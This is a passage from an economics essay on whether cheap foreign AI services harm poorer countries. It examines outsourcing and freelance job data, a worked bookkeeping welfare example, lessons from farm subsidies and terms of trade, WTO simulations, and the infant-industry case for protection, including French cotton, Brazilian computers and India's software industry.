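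Outsourced office work, the part that Cheng worries about most, looks weaker. Reuters reported in October 2025 that this part of the industry employed about 1.65 million people in India. Net hiring fell from 177,000 in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23 to fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years, according to the staffing firm TeamLease Digital. AI may have contributed, but the timing suggests other causes as well. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the drop began before AI agents could reliably handle a phone call.

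Falling pay in India's IT industry is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers there. Large IT companies have offered new engineering graduates roughly 300,000 to 400,000 rupees a year for more than a decade, which is a steep cut after inflation. Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT, because there were too many graduates.

The World Bank tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing job advertisements in South Asia before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Advertisements for occupations with high exposure to AI fell by 1.6 per cent relative to those with low exposure. For the most exposed white-collar occupations, in which AI can readily do the work, they fell by about 20 per cent. The drop was larger at the local branches of multinational companies than at firms without foreign customers. This is consistent with the call-centre arithmetic, since multinationals compare AI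 with costs all over the world.

Across 84 economies, job advertisements for work that AI can do fell sharply in rich countries after ChatGPT's release. The fall elsewhere was small and could have been chance. Advertisements reflect hiring by large companies reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to the work of freelancers and family businesses, which rarely advertise.

The Philippine industry has so far shown little sign of decline. Its trade association, IBPAP, counted 1.57 million workers and $32.5 billion of revenue in 2022, and 1.82 million workers and $38 billion in 2024. (The World Bank's figure of about 1.3 million workers covers a narrower industry.) Revenue per worker stayed at around $20,800. If AI had been doing much of the work, companies would have needed fewer workers per dollar of revenue, unless they had passed all the savings on to clients.

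Kenya has much less to lose today. Knowledge-intensive services such as finance, IT and professional work provided only 2 per cent of its jobs between 2006 and 2019, though they produced 19 per cent of its economic growth. Cheng notes that the government wants a million new outsourcing jobs in five years. If those jobs never come, no loss will appear in employment statistics, and it will be hard to tell whether AI was responsible or the target was always unrealistic.

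### Freelance platforms

The clearest evidence of lost work comes from websites where clients hire freelancers for small jobs. These jobs meet the replacement condition early because they are short, mostly written, easy for the client to check, and don't require anyone to build a system first.

A 2023 study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related occupations on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, got 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 per cent less a month. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that on a large freelance platform, job posts for writing, coding and other work open to automation fell by 21 per cent within eight months of the release, relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. A 2025 study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills such as writing and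 translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below its previous trend, while demand for some skills that complement AI grew.

These studies measure different things, which explains some of the differences in their results. A freelancer who already has regular clients may keep them while new job posts decline. All three studies compare exposed work with less exposed work on the same kind of platform, so a general slump after the pandemic should not have produced the result. They cannot show how much of the loss fell on poorer countries, where many of the freelancers live.

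The wider research on offshoring is mixed, according to the World Bank. Some studies find that AI increased the office work companies send to poorer countries by making workers there more productive. Others find no measurable effect, and the losses appear mainly on online platforms. A company with a five-year outsourcing contract is slower to change than a client with a $50 job, so the platform losses may be an early sign of losses in call centres. They may also be specific to platforms, because so much of the work there is simple writing.

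### Young industries and old ones

Few of the businesses that appear in complaints about AI are nascent industries. India's outsourcing companies have sold to foreigners for decades, and the Philippines has one of the world's largest call-centre industries. Indian exam coaching is a mature business with national chains, and translation and bookkeeping are older still. AI may do great harm to all of them, but they do not need time to learn how to compete with other people.

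The formal outsourcing industries in Kenya and Rwanda are young, as are the start-ups that build products on foreign models and the firms that adapt models to languages such as Swahili or Hausa. The start-ups exist because of cheap AI, so nobody can compare their sales before and after it arrived.

### Forecasts that have come due

In July 2023, Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, predicted that most outsourced coders in India would lose their jobs within a year or two. India's technology industry grew over that period. In April 2024, K. Krithivasan, the head of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, told the Financial Times that AI could leave very little need for call centres in as little as a year. In August 2026, the World Bank still described Philippine outsourcing as an important source of jobs. TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut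 about 12,000 jobs, 2 per cent of its staff, which Krithivasan blamed on a skills mismatch rather than on AI.

A more cautious forecast has held up better. *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector*, a June 2024 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicted that AI would disrupt the growth of poorer countries' IT industries because the services they export are the easiest to automate. Slower hiring in India fits this prediction, although the slowdown began before the report came out. The Philippine industry kept growing in 2024.

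Cheng forecasts that Indian outsourcing will lose perhaps half a million jobs between December 2025 and December 2028, or some 170,000 a year. The industry employs 1.65 million people, so about 30 per cent of its jobs would go. Few workers would need to be sacked, since call centres lose many of their staff every year and could shrink by not replacing them.

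## Who gains and who loses when an import becomes cheap

A country can lose service jobs to AI and still become richer overall if its buyers save more than its workers lose. In the second invented country, 100,000 firms each pay a local bookkeeper $10 a month. Suppose a foreign AI service then offers bookkeeping for $2 a month, and another 40,000 firms start to buy bookkeeping.

The 100,000 existing clients save $8 each per month, or $800,000 in total. The new clients gain less, because none of them thought the work was worth $10. Their gains range from a cent, for a client who would have paid $2.01, to nearly $8, for one who would have paid $9.99. If demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, they gain $4 each on average, or $160,000. Buyers gain $960,000 a month in all.

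The most efficient local bookkeeper will work for $4 a client. Higher prices draw in more bookkeepers, again in a straight line, until at $10 they serve all 100,000 firms. Their producer surplus averages $3 a client, or $300,000 a month. At $2 no local bookkeeper will do the work, so they lose all of that surplus. The country gains $960,000 − $300,000 = $660,000 a month. The $280,000 a month it now pays the foreign supplier is already subtracted, because the $960,000 is what buyers gain after paying.

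Dumping causes very little of the bookkeepers' loss. If the supplier charged its home price of $5, bookkeepers would keep about 17,000 clients and $8,300 of surplus, but would still lose more than $290,000. Cutting the price from $5 to $2 eliminates that $8,300 and benefits buyers by $397,500.

### What the sum leaves out

Clients used to pay bookkeepers $1 million a month, but the calculation counts only $300,000 of that as a loss because it assumes that the bookkeepers' time, and anything else they used, can earn the other $700,000 elsewhere. If all of these resources stood idle, the country would be $40,000 a month worse off. If half did, it would still gain $310,000 a month. A year in which every bookkeeper was out of work would cost the country $480,000, which it would recover in the first month after they all found other jobs. Unemployment alone therefore reverses the result only if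 nearly everyone stays out of work, which is close to what Levy Yeyati assumes with his wage floor. The calculation understates the harm of a real slump, because unemployed bookkeepers also spend less in local shops.

The losses are also much more concentrated than the gains. Suppose each bookkeeper has 20 clients and no costs except time. A typical bookkeeper's income falls from $200 a month to $140 in another job, while each former client saves $8 a month. The most efficient bookkeepers lose the most, $120 a month, because their bookkeeping income was furthest above what they could earn elsewhere. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, the gains still outweigh the losses unless the clients are more than 3.2 times as rich as the bookkeepers. Small shopkeepers are probably not that rich, but the owners of larger companies may be.

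Governments may lose tax revenue. If a tenth of the bookkeepers' fees went to the government, and neither the foreign supplier nor the bookkeepers in their new jobs paid any tax, the country's gain would fall by $100,000, to $560,000. The calculation also treats the bookkeepers' costs as fixed, though those costs might have fallen with practice.

### Net buyers and net sellers

Many people both buy and sell the same product, and for them the effect of a price change depends on which they do more. As a first approximation,

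change in income = (amount sold − amount bought) × change in price

A family that sells 300 kilos of maize a year and buys 100 is a net seller of 200 kilos, so it loses 200 pesos when the price falls by a peso a kilo. A neighbour who sells none and buys 100 kilos gains 100 pesos.

The same rule applies to countries. Haiti's net cereal imports averaged 1.3 per cent of its national income in the 1990s (McMillan, Zwane and Ashraf, 2005, *My Policies or Yours*). If dumping made those imports about 16 per cent cheaper, IATP's average rate for rice, Haiti saved roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of its income each year, though its rice farmers lost. Mali imported few cereals but earned almost 2 per cent of its income from non-food farm exports, chiefly cotton. Subsidised grain helped Mali slightly, but subsidised cotton probably hurt it more.

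Haiti is the more typical case. McMillan and colleagues looked at 99 developing countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that the poorest of them spent the largest share of their income on cereal imports in every decade. Cereals are among the crops that rich countries support most. The pattern barely changed in thirty years, which casts doubt on the idea that dumping turned exporters into importers during that period.

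### Did farm subsidies make poor people poorer?

A country can gain from cheap food while many of its poor farmers lose. McMillan and colleagues tested for this by calculating how heavily rich countries supported the crops that each of 75 developing countries grew, then checking whether a country's poverty rose when support for its crops did. They weighted the crops by each country's 1970 output so that later subsidies could not change the weights. They found no reliable link with poverty or average income. The test was weak because most countries had only two or three measurements of poverty, and it left out cotton.

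In surveys of Mexican maize farmers with less than five hectares, 56 per cent in 1991 and 57 per cent in 2000 said they never sold any maize. These families lost no cash when the price fell, and most of them probably bought some maize and so gained.

Most medium-sized farmers did sell maize, as did more than four in ten of the smallest. Between 1992 and 2000, maize-growing families in the middle third by farm income lost almost half of that income, or 276 pesos a month. Higher government payments and money from relatives offset 161 pesos of the loss. Farm income rose by about a third among families in the top third, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. The study does not follow farm labourers, whose wages may have fallen with the price of maize.

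American subsidies had little to do with the fall in the maize price. The estimates that McMillan and colleagues cite for the world maize price without those subsidies range from 3 per cent lower to 2.9 per cent higher. A rise of 3 per cent would have given the poorest farmers at most 6 pesos a month, or 63 US cents. Mexico's own policy mattered far more. Mexican farmers received an average of 1.61 times the border price from 1986 to 1995, and 1.17 times from 1996 to 2002, after the government cut its price support and opened the market. This evidence concerns subsidies, not dumping as IATP defines it.

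A decade later, Tedesco, Pelloni and Trovato (2015), in *OECD Agricultural Subsidies and Poverty Rates in Lower Income Countries*, repeated the cross-country test with more years of data and with cotton included. They covered 67 countries from 1978 to 2009 and also used a method that groups countries by how their poverty rates respond to the subsidies. They found that rich-country farm support made poverty worse in most of the main food-exporting countries, while the effect on food importers was close to zero or undetectable.

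The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both fit the rule for net buyers and sellers, and the later one had better data for identifying the losers. Most of the losers lived outside the poorest countries. In the Cairns Group, a club of farm exporters that includes Brazil and Thailand, an average of 12 per cent of people lived on less than $1.25 a day, compared with 27 per cent in the food-importing countries.

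Jensen and Yotov (2011), in *Agricultural Policy, Gravity and Welfare*, estimated crop by crop how American and European farm support affects prices in 69 countries. They used a gravity model, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if trade between them is costly. They found that both the United States and the European Union in effect subsidise consumers in the rest of the world. If the United States stopped supporting wheat, prices would rise noticeably in small, poor countries that depend on American wheat, and farmers in Canada, Mexico and some other Latin American countries would gain most. The model holds each country's harvest fixed and uses data only from 2001, so it cannot show whether farmers in poorer countries would have grown more over time.

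### Terms of trade

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. They improve when imports get cheaper, so the country can buy more with what it sells. It can lose this gain if the technology that made its imports cheaper also lowers the price of its exports.

The economist Paul Samuelson set out both cases with invented numbers in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004). In his example, the United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People in both countries split their spending equally between the goods. Samuelson measures a country's real income as the square root of the product of the amounts of the two goods it consumes.

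| | US real income per worker | China's real income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| China becomes 4 times better at good 2, its export | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| China becomes 16 times better at good 1, the US export | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the third row, Americans get four times as much of good 2 for the same exports, and their income doubles. In the last row, China can make good 1 for itself, so the two countries have no reason to trade and the United States loses all its gains from trade. All its workers still have jobs, but their wages buy less for as long as the technology lasts. Samuelson's real-life example was call handling that had moved from South Dakota to Bombay, work that AI may now take from Bombay.

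Samuelson also gives a three-good case that is closer to the bookkeepers' case. At first, both countries make the third good for themselves. Then China's productivity in it doubles, which is just enough to close the American industry. The United States trades more but ends up poorer. In his figures, an American wage buys no more of the third good than before and half as much of good 2, because Chinese wages have risen and the displaced Americans have moved into making good 1.

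The bookkeepers' country does better because its import is much cheaper, at $2 rather than $10. If it exports $20 million of goods a month, it has to raise its export revenue by about 1.4 per cent to pay the AI supplier $280,000. The $660,000 gain would disappear only if selling the extra goods pushed down the price of all its exports by about 3.3 per cent. A small country that sells coffee or clothing into a large world market is unlikely to move prices that much.

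The last row of the table applies to a country that sells office work. The Philippine outsourcing industry had revenue of $38 billion in 2024, mostly from foreign clients. If competition from AI cut its prices by 10 per cent and it kept all its work, the country would lose up to $3.8 billion a year. It would break even only if Filipino buyers saved about that much on the services they buy. The industry's own use of AI could make this worse. If call centres halved their prices and foreign clients sent only 20 per cent more work, export revenue would fall by 40 per cent, and the country would gain only if the displaced workers could make up the difference elsewhere. Samuelson shows that China, too, can lose from its own productivity gains if foreigners buy little more when the price falls.

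Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model the fall in export prices directly. A poorer country sells labour-intensive products to rich countries, which combine them with capital:

world output = K^α × L^(1−α)

In this model, which pools labour from all countries, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and labour-saving AI raises α. World output grows, but labour gets a smaller share of it. If there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, output rises by about 7 per cent and labour's total income falls by about 11 per cent. A country with only labour to sell loses the same 11 per cent of its income. With far more capital per worker (above about five units when α is 0.4), the extra output would outweigh the smaller share and labour would gain.

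The short-run loss need not last. If AI makes capital more productive, investors build more of it, and in the simplest version of the model this eventually leaves workers better off than before. This may not happen if a third input, such as land or minerals, is scarce and its owners capture the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that a government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but the Philippine government cannot tax an American bank on the money it saves by closing a contract in Manila.

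A real loss from trade does not make a tariff a good remedy, and Samuelson warned that countries that protect themselves against such a loss often do themselves further harm. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a prominent defender of globalisation, accepted Samuelson's model but doubted that it described much of the real economy.

### The WTO's simulations

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* estimates how much AI could add to the GDP of each group of countries between 2025 and 2040. In its model, which covers many industries and regions at once, AI lowers the cost of trading, for example by translating documents, and takes over some of workers' tasks, doing them more productively. The percentages below are total gains over the fifteen years, compared with a world without these changes.

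| Scenario | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer economies do not catch up | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| They close half of the gap in digital infrastructure | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| They also partly catch up in how well they use AI | 15.3% | about 14% | 12.4% |
| They catch up in producing AI services | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Every group gains in every scenario. In the first, a low-income country grows more slowly than a rich one, so its income goes from a tenth of the rich country's to about 9.5 per cent. The second scenario changes the infrastructure and also assumes that AI helps medium-skilled workers most, whereas the first assumes that it helps high-skilled workers most.

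The last row weakens the growth case for a poor country building its own AI industry. Low-income countries gain no more from becoming better at producing AI services than from better infrastructure. The WTO explains that most of the gain comes from using AI, because countries can easily import AI services and the AI sector remains small, at about 2 per cent of world output in 2040.

The simulations are much weaker evidence on whether a country could lose in absolute terms. The economists assumed the productivity gains, basing them on a study whose middle estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year. The WTO also cites an estimate of about 0.07, which would probably make the gains much smaller. The model also assumes that AI takes over only about 3 per cent of low-skilled workers' tasks and 7 to 9 per cent of other workers' tasks, and employment rises in the results. Levy Yeyati's assumptions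 are close to the opposite. The results are also averages for income groups, so they cannot show what happens to a single country that depends on call centres.

The 2 per cent figure may prove too low. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly 0.1 per cent of world GDP over a year, and Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. The WTO warns that if the AI sector outgrows its assumptions, employment and real wages could both fall for medium- and high-skilled workers. Even in the main scenarios, the return on capital rises by about 14 per cent relative to the average wage, and workers in most poorer countries own little of the capital that AI runs on.

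### How far food is a guide to AI services

Cheap imports of food and AI services help buyers and hurt producers of close substitutes. In both cases, little of the producers' loss comes from exporters selling below cost. Mexican policy caused most of the fall in Mexico's maize price, and most of the bookkeepers' loss comes from AI that would undercut them even at its full price.

The poorest Mexican maize-growing families spent about 15 per cent of their budget on maize products, so a fall of a quarter in the price of those products would have saved them almost 4 per cent of that budget. Poor families spend almost nothing on bookkeeping or translation, so they would save little directly if AI made these services cheaper. They may gain a little if their local shop passes on its own savings from AI, and more if a free chatbot answers a medical or legal question that they could never have paid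 anyone to answer.

Many small farmers were protected from falling maize prices because they ate what they grew. Translators lack this protection because they must sell nearly all their work. In bookkeeping, the closest equivalent to a subsistence farmer is a shopkeeper who does their own accounts. That shopkeeper loses nothing when AI arrives and may be one of the 40,000 new clients.

A fall in the price of office services threatens a much smaller part of a poor country's workforce than a fall in the price of grain. Farming employs more than half of all workers in low-income countries, while the WTO puts only about 5 per cent of jobs in those countries in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 30 per cent in high-income countries.

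Cheap imported maize helps farmers who feed it to pigs, but not those who grow maize. Cheap AI can also help the people it competes with. If it halved the time needed to do a client's accounts, the cheapest local bookkeeper could only just match the foreign service's price of $2.

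## Whether a lost industry would have become competitive

If a few years of protection would teach the second invented country's bookkeepers to keep accounts for less than the import costs, the country might do better to keep the import out, even though it would give up $660,000 a month in the meantime. Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, and the German economist Friedrich List argued this way for their countries' young factories. Economists call it the infant-industry argument, and it needs all of these premises:

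1. Local firms cannot match the import price today.
2. Their costs would fall with practice.
3. Costs would fall far enough for the industry to survive without protection. This is the test of the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill.
4. The later gains would repay the cost of protection, with interest. The economist Charles Bastable added this test in the 1880s.
5. Private investors will not pay for the learning themselves.
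6. The government can pick a suitable industry and will stop protecting it on time.

Mill's test alone would allow protection that does more harm than good. The economist Arvind Panagariya explains in The 1991 Project's *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade* that protection is justified only if future profits more than offset current losses.

### Why investors might not pay for the learning

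Many good companies lose money at first. Suppose a firm will lose $1 million a year for five years and then earn $1 million a year forever. At 5 per cent interest, the losses are worth $4.3 million today and the profits $15.7 million. Investors should be willing to cover the losses, so the firm needs no government help.

Investors may refuse to fund a new firm if its know-how can leak. Once the firm has worked out how to do the job cheaply, rivals can hire its staff or copy its methods, and competition then pushes the price down to cost. The country gains from the low price, but the firm never gets its money back. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005) treats this learning spillover as a main requirement for protection.

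Investors may also refuse because credit is expensive. At 25 per cent interest, the present value of the same firm's losses is $2.7 million, and that of its later profits is only $1.3 million. If the bank charges 25 per cent because most such firms fail, it is right to turn this one down. But if it charges that much because it cannot judge a software company with no buildings to pledge as collateral, a good project goes unfunded.

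Paying for training or guaranteeing loans would address these problems directly. A ban on imports makes every buyer pay more and leaves both problems in place, because staff can still leave for rivals and the bank still cannot judge software companies.

### A five-year ban on foreign bookkeeping

Suppose the country bans the $2 foreign service for five years and so gives up $660,000 a month. At 5 per cent interest, that loss comes to about $34.3 million in today's money.

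When the ban ends, local firms can do the work for $1.50 a month per client. Buyers save 50 cents a month on each of 140,000 clients, and another 2,500 firms start to buy, so the gain is about $70,600 a month. Because the gain starts only after five years, it is worth only $13.3 million today, even if it lasts forever. The industry passes Mill's test but fails Bastable's by about $21 million.

Benefits outside the local bookkeeping market would have to fill that gap, such as software companies that former bookkeepers might start. Exports could also fill it, but the industry would need about 220,000 foreign clients, each bringing in a profit of 50 cents a month. That is over one and a half times as many as it has at home.

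The $34.3 million figure is based on the assumption that local firms learn nothing useful until the last day of the ban. In the second row of the table, the monthly cost of the ban instead falls steadily to zero. In the last two rows, the import price falls each year.

| | Import price after the ban | Cost of the ban today | Later gain today | Spillovers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import stays at $2, local firms reach $1.50 at the end | $2.00 | $34.3m | $13.3m | $21.0m |
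| The same, but the ban's monthly cost falls steadily to zero | $2.00 | $17.8m | $13.3m | $4.5m |
| Import price falls 10% a year, local firms reach $1.50 | $1.18 | $36.8m | none | $36.8m |
| Import price falls 20% a year, local firms end up a quarter cheaper and stay so | $0.66 | $38.9m | $0.9m | $38.0m |

A fall of only 5.6 per cent a year takes the import's price from $2 to $1.50 in five years, and any faster fall leaves the local firms uncompetitive when the ban ends. In the last row, local firms undercut the import permanently, yet the ban is a worse bargain than in any other row, because saving a quarter of the price of a very cheap service is worth very little.

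AI prices have been falling much faster than 5.6 per cent a year, but a bookkeeping service also pays for sales and support, which may not get cheaper as quickly. By this calculation, the case for the ban is therefore strongest where the foreign price has stopped falling.

### Krugman on lock-in

A country can also fail to get an industry simply because another country started first. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences of Mrs. Thatcher*, modelled two countries that both learn by doing. A country's productivity in an industry depends on its experience, which is everything it has produced so far plus a fraction d of everything the other country has produced. If only one country makes the product, its lead eventually settles at

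productivity gap = (1 ÷ d)^e

where e measures how fast people learn. With e at 0.3, each doubling of experience cuts costs by about 19 per cent. If a tenth of foreign experience gets through, the gap is 10^0.3, or about 2. A follower whose wages are 40 per cent of the leader's will win the industry anyway. A follower whose wages are 60 per cent will not, though it would be the cheaper producer if it had the same experience.

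In that second country, temporary protection can have a permanent effect. If the government keeps an import out until home firms have caught up, the industry stays after the barrier is removed. The government can then do the same with another industry, but each one is harder to win than the last because wages rise as more industries arrive.

AI fits this model poorly in two respects. Low wages are a follower's main advantage, but they help little when a company's largest expense is chips, which cost at least as much in Lagos as in Virginia. The fraction d also varies a great deal. If d were 1, there would be no gap and nothing to protect against. A company that publishes an AI model's weights hands over much of the result of its experience but keeps the know-how for training the next model.

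### Melitz on when protection pays

In Melitz's model, local firms eventually stop learning. Until then, each unit costs more to make than it will in the long run, and these extra costs add up to the cost of learning. If the first million units cost an average of $3 more than they would in the long run, the total is $3 million whether the industry takes two years or six to make them (leaving interest aside). Protection is worthwhile if the yearly benefits of a mature industry add up to more than this total.

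The benefit to buyers of having a local industry depends heavily on how different the local product is. If local firms end up exactly as efficient as foreign ones and make exactly the same thing, buyers gain nothing from having them, and no learning cost is worth paying. The benefit is larger if buyers value the local version for itself, or if local firms end up clearly cheaper. Even a very low final cost may not justify the cost of learning if the industry starts far behind or learns slowly.

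Melitz agrees with most economists that a subsidy the government can adjust every year is better than a tariff. But governments find protection hard to withdraw. If the level of protection has to stay fixed for years, Melitz finds that a limit on the quantity of imports is better than a tariff. As local firms improve, buyers want fewer imports, so the limit gradually stops having an effect, while a tariff keeps raising prices after the firms have finished learning.

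The model assumes that know-how spreads completely among local firms and not at all across borders. This assumption is reasonable for nineteenth-century cotton mills but poorly suited to software that anyone can download.

### French cotton

The effect of protection is hard to measure because governments choose which industries to protect, and they may choose ones that would have succeeded anyway. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) avoids this problem by using Napoleon's 1806 ban on British goods on the Continent, which protected some parts of France more than others for reasons unrelated to their promise in cotton. British traders could still smuggle goods in through the Mediterranean and Spain, but the northern routes were much harder, so the north of France got far more protection than the south.

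French spinners needed time to learn before they could compete with Britain's. The 2015 version of Juhász's paper cites estimates of 900 spinning jennies in France in 1790 and 18,000 in Britain. Just before the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

During the blockade, the better-protected regions added more spinning machinery and kept their lead. For each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the protection, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in these regions were also more productive 30 years later. The wider benefit to local industry lasted into the second half of the century and then disappeared.

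This is good evidence that learning by doing can be strong enough to change where an industry locates. It is less informative about the two classic tests. France kept tariffs on cotton after the war, so many mills may have needed them, though French cotton exports rose substantially. Juhász did not add up what the blockade cost French buyers of cloth, which Bastable's test requires.

Juhász does not recommend copying the blockade. She notes in Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily than they could then. Britain banned exports of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French spies could get the blueprints, but mill owners still depended on British workers to show them how to use the machines.

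The real price of the finest British yarn had fallen about tenfold in ten years, yet France still caught up. An industry in a country that is behind can sometimes survive a rapid fall in import prices if it can get the same machines.

### Brazilian computers

Brazil deliberately did what France had done by accident. From 1977 its military government protected local makers of computer equipment, and it shut foreign companies out of microcomputers. Brazilian firms copied IBM and Apple designs. In *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995), Luzio and Greenstein compared the prices of Brazilian machines with those of American machines of the same capability.

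The protected firms did learn, and quality-adjusted prices fell about 4.6 per cent a quarter from 1984 to 1990, according to Luzio and Greenstein's 1993 working paper. But American prices were falling too, and a Brazilian computer still cost 70 to 100 per cent more than its equivalent abroad. The industry trailed the world market by three to five years throughout. The published paper estimates the loss to buyers at nearly 20 per cent of Brazil's spending on microcomputers, down from 33 per cent in the working paper.

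Some of the damage came from protecting Brazilian parts suppliers. Computer makers had to buy from them, at two to five times the world price for basics such as transistors and picture tubes. Inspectors could easily check large companies and public offices, so these had to buy Brazilian machines. Everyone else could turn to smugglers, who according to one estimate had 65 per cent of the market by 1991.

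Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, promised to end the protection. Prices then fell by about 15 per cent a quarter, and several firms declined steeply. Many engineers lost their jobs, and most of the rest became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. After about fifteen years, the industry had failed Mill's test. The estimates leave out the engineers' later work elsewhere, for example in banking software, so they may overstate the loss a little.

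Brazil's computer makers seem a closer match for AI than French spinners do, because their product changed every year and its best parts came from abroad. The main difference is that a bookkeeping company in 2026 can download a good open-weight model for free, whereas a Brazilian firm in 1985 had to pay high prices for its chips.

### What the wider record adds

For decades, economists pointed out that the industries governments protected most tended to perform worst. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, show that this is weak evidence against protection, because the same pattern will appear whether a corrupt government is rewarding its friends or an honest one is giving the most help to the industries with the worst problems and only partly solving them.

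Newer studies look for protection that arose by chance or for outside reasons, as Juhász did, and they are kinder to the policy. The clearest success is South Korea's drive into heavy industry and chemicals in the 1970s. The government wanted to be able to make its own weapons, and neither the World Bank nor anyone else would fund the projects. Nathan Lane found that the chosen industries raised output and productivity, and that their customers benefited too. (Other researchers find that the drive also sent some capital to the wrong places.)

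Industrial policy was less successful in other cases. North American shipbuilders that were better protected from British rivals switched from wood to metal sooner, but there is little sign they ever became competitive in world markets. A study of many countries' steel policies linked them to lower exports by steel-buying industries in poorer countries, the opposite of Korea's experience.

Juhász and colleagues do not think governments need to pick winners reliably, as long as they can withdraw support from losers. Brazil's government withdrew support from its computer makers only after an election.

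International institutions have shifted in the same direction. IMF (2025) uses a model to show that support can help an industry catch up if its firms learn by producing, while IMF's *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (2026) reports mixed results in practice. In The Standard's *Leaning heavily on tariffs blunts developing nations industrial push World Bank says*, the World Bank's Indermit Gill says the bank's old advice against industrial policy has "the practical value of a floppy disk", but he still thinks governments use sweeping tariffs and subsidies too often.

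Low-income countries also spread their efforts thinly. Their development plans target an average of 13 industries, more than twice as many as those of rich countries, according to the World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development*. Tariffs and rules favouring local suppliers suit industries that can reach an efficient size, according to a World Bank briefing. For many AI products, a country of five million people is probably too small to support an industry of that size.

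### How far India protected its software industry

India mostly protected industries other than software, though people sometimes cite its software companies as infant industries that grew up under protection. In the 1970s the government restricted computer imports and told foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian subsidiaries. IBM left in 1978 rather than comply. Its departure gave Indian firms such as TCS more room to grow, and their engineers got used to working with many kinds of computer.

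The duties on computers, though, raised costs for software firms, which had to promise exports to get permission to import the machines they needed. In 1984 the government cut the duty on hardware from 135 to 60 per cent. Around 1990 it set up software parks where exporters got duty-free equipment, satellite links and tax breaks. Software exports rose from roughly $100 million a year in 1990 to around $6 billion a decade later. India's computer makers, which had much more protection, never had comparable success abroad.

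India's experience supports public spending on engineering colleges and telecoms much more than it supports import bans. Indian programmers learned mainly by working for foreign clients on foreign equipment.

### Where learning is possible in an AI industry

The infant-industry argument is much stronger for some layers of an AI industry than for others. *The Case for an Industrial Policy Approach to AI Sector of Pakistan* (Hussain and Rizwan, 2024) divides the industry into basic infrastructure (such as internet access), computing, models, and services and products. It places most Pakistani AI companies in the last layer, where they do custom development and data labelling, often for clients abroad, on foreign cloud computers.

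Cheap foreign AI blocks entry most plainly in the training of frontier models, because a newcomer could not charge enough to cover its costs while ChatGPT is free. But a newcomer would also need enormous sums, since a year of computing at Anthropic's recent rate would cost about a tenth of Pakistan's national income. The resulting model would be a close substitute for foreign ones, and Melitz finds protection least worthwhile in that case.

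A small number of engineers hold the know-how for training, and they can move to California. Hussain and Rizwan list the export of AI talent as an opportunity, since money from workers abroad is already about a tenth of Pakistan's GDP. That money helps the families who receive it, but a government that has paid for the training loses the spillover that justified the spending.

Adapting open-weight models is more promising. A company that builds a Hausa medical assistant learns how to collect recordings, which mistakes matter to nurses, and how to test the answers with people who speak the language. Cheap foreign AI helps such companies because a foreign developer has already paid for most of the training. Their product also differs from the import, which makes it more promising under Melitz's result.

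The next foreign model may work well in Hausa. That would make the company's product obsolete, but its recordings and staff would be just as useful for adapting a newer model. If the company published the recordings, rivals could use them too. That would be a true spillover, and a government could fund it without restricting imports.

Local application firms build their products on foreign AI models. They learn details that a foreign supplier may never bother with, such as how a country's tax office wants its forms filled in. A ban on foreign AI services would hurt these firms, as expensive local parts hurt Brazil's computer makers. Cheap AI blocks them only when the supplier gives away a finished product like theirs.

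A bookkeeper working by hand will not get from $10 a client to $1.50 through practice alone. Local firms that reach $1.50 will almost certainly do it with AI, perhaps by running an open-weight model themselves. They would then be learning to sell and check automated accounts, and they could start doing that today without a ban.

Services performed by people may still have one learning problem. An accounting firm trains its juniors by giving them simple entries to make. If AI makes the entries, fewer juniors will become auditors ten years later. Levy Yeyati describes this gradual loss of skill. Subsidised apprenticeships would address it at a lower cost than keeping AI out of every business.

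### The case for import substitution in AI

Import substitution means replacing imports with domestic products, usually behind tariffs and with state support. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) propose it for AI in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*. Like Danish, they object that poorer countries mostly get the badly paid work, such as labelling data for about $8 a day, which also teaches people little. They want governments to pay for AI education and infrastructure, fund local developers, and limit how far foreign companies can take part in or profit from domestic AI work. Their model is South Korea, the home of Samsung.

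They concede that import substitution needs skilled people, careful management of foreign currency and a government that can work closely with companies, and that without these it can leave a country with less industry than before. They also want countries to keep absorbing foreign technology and expertise.

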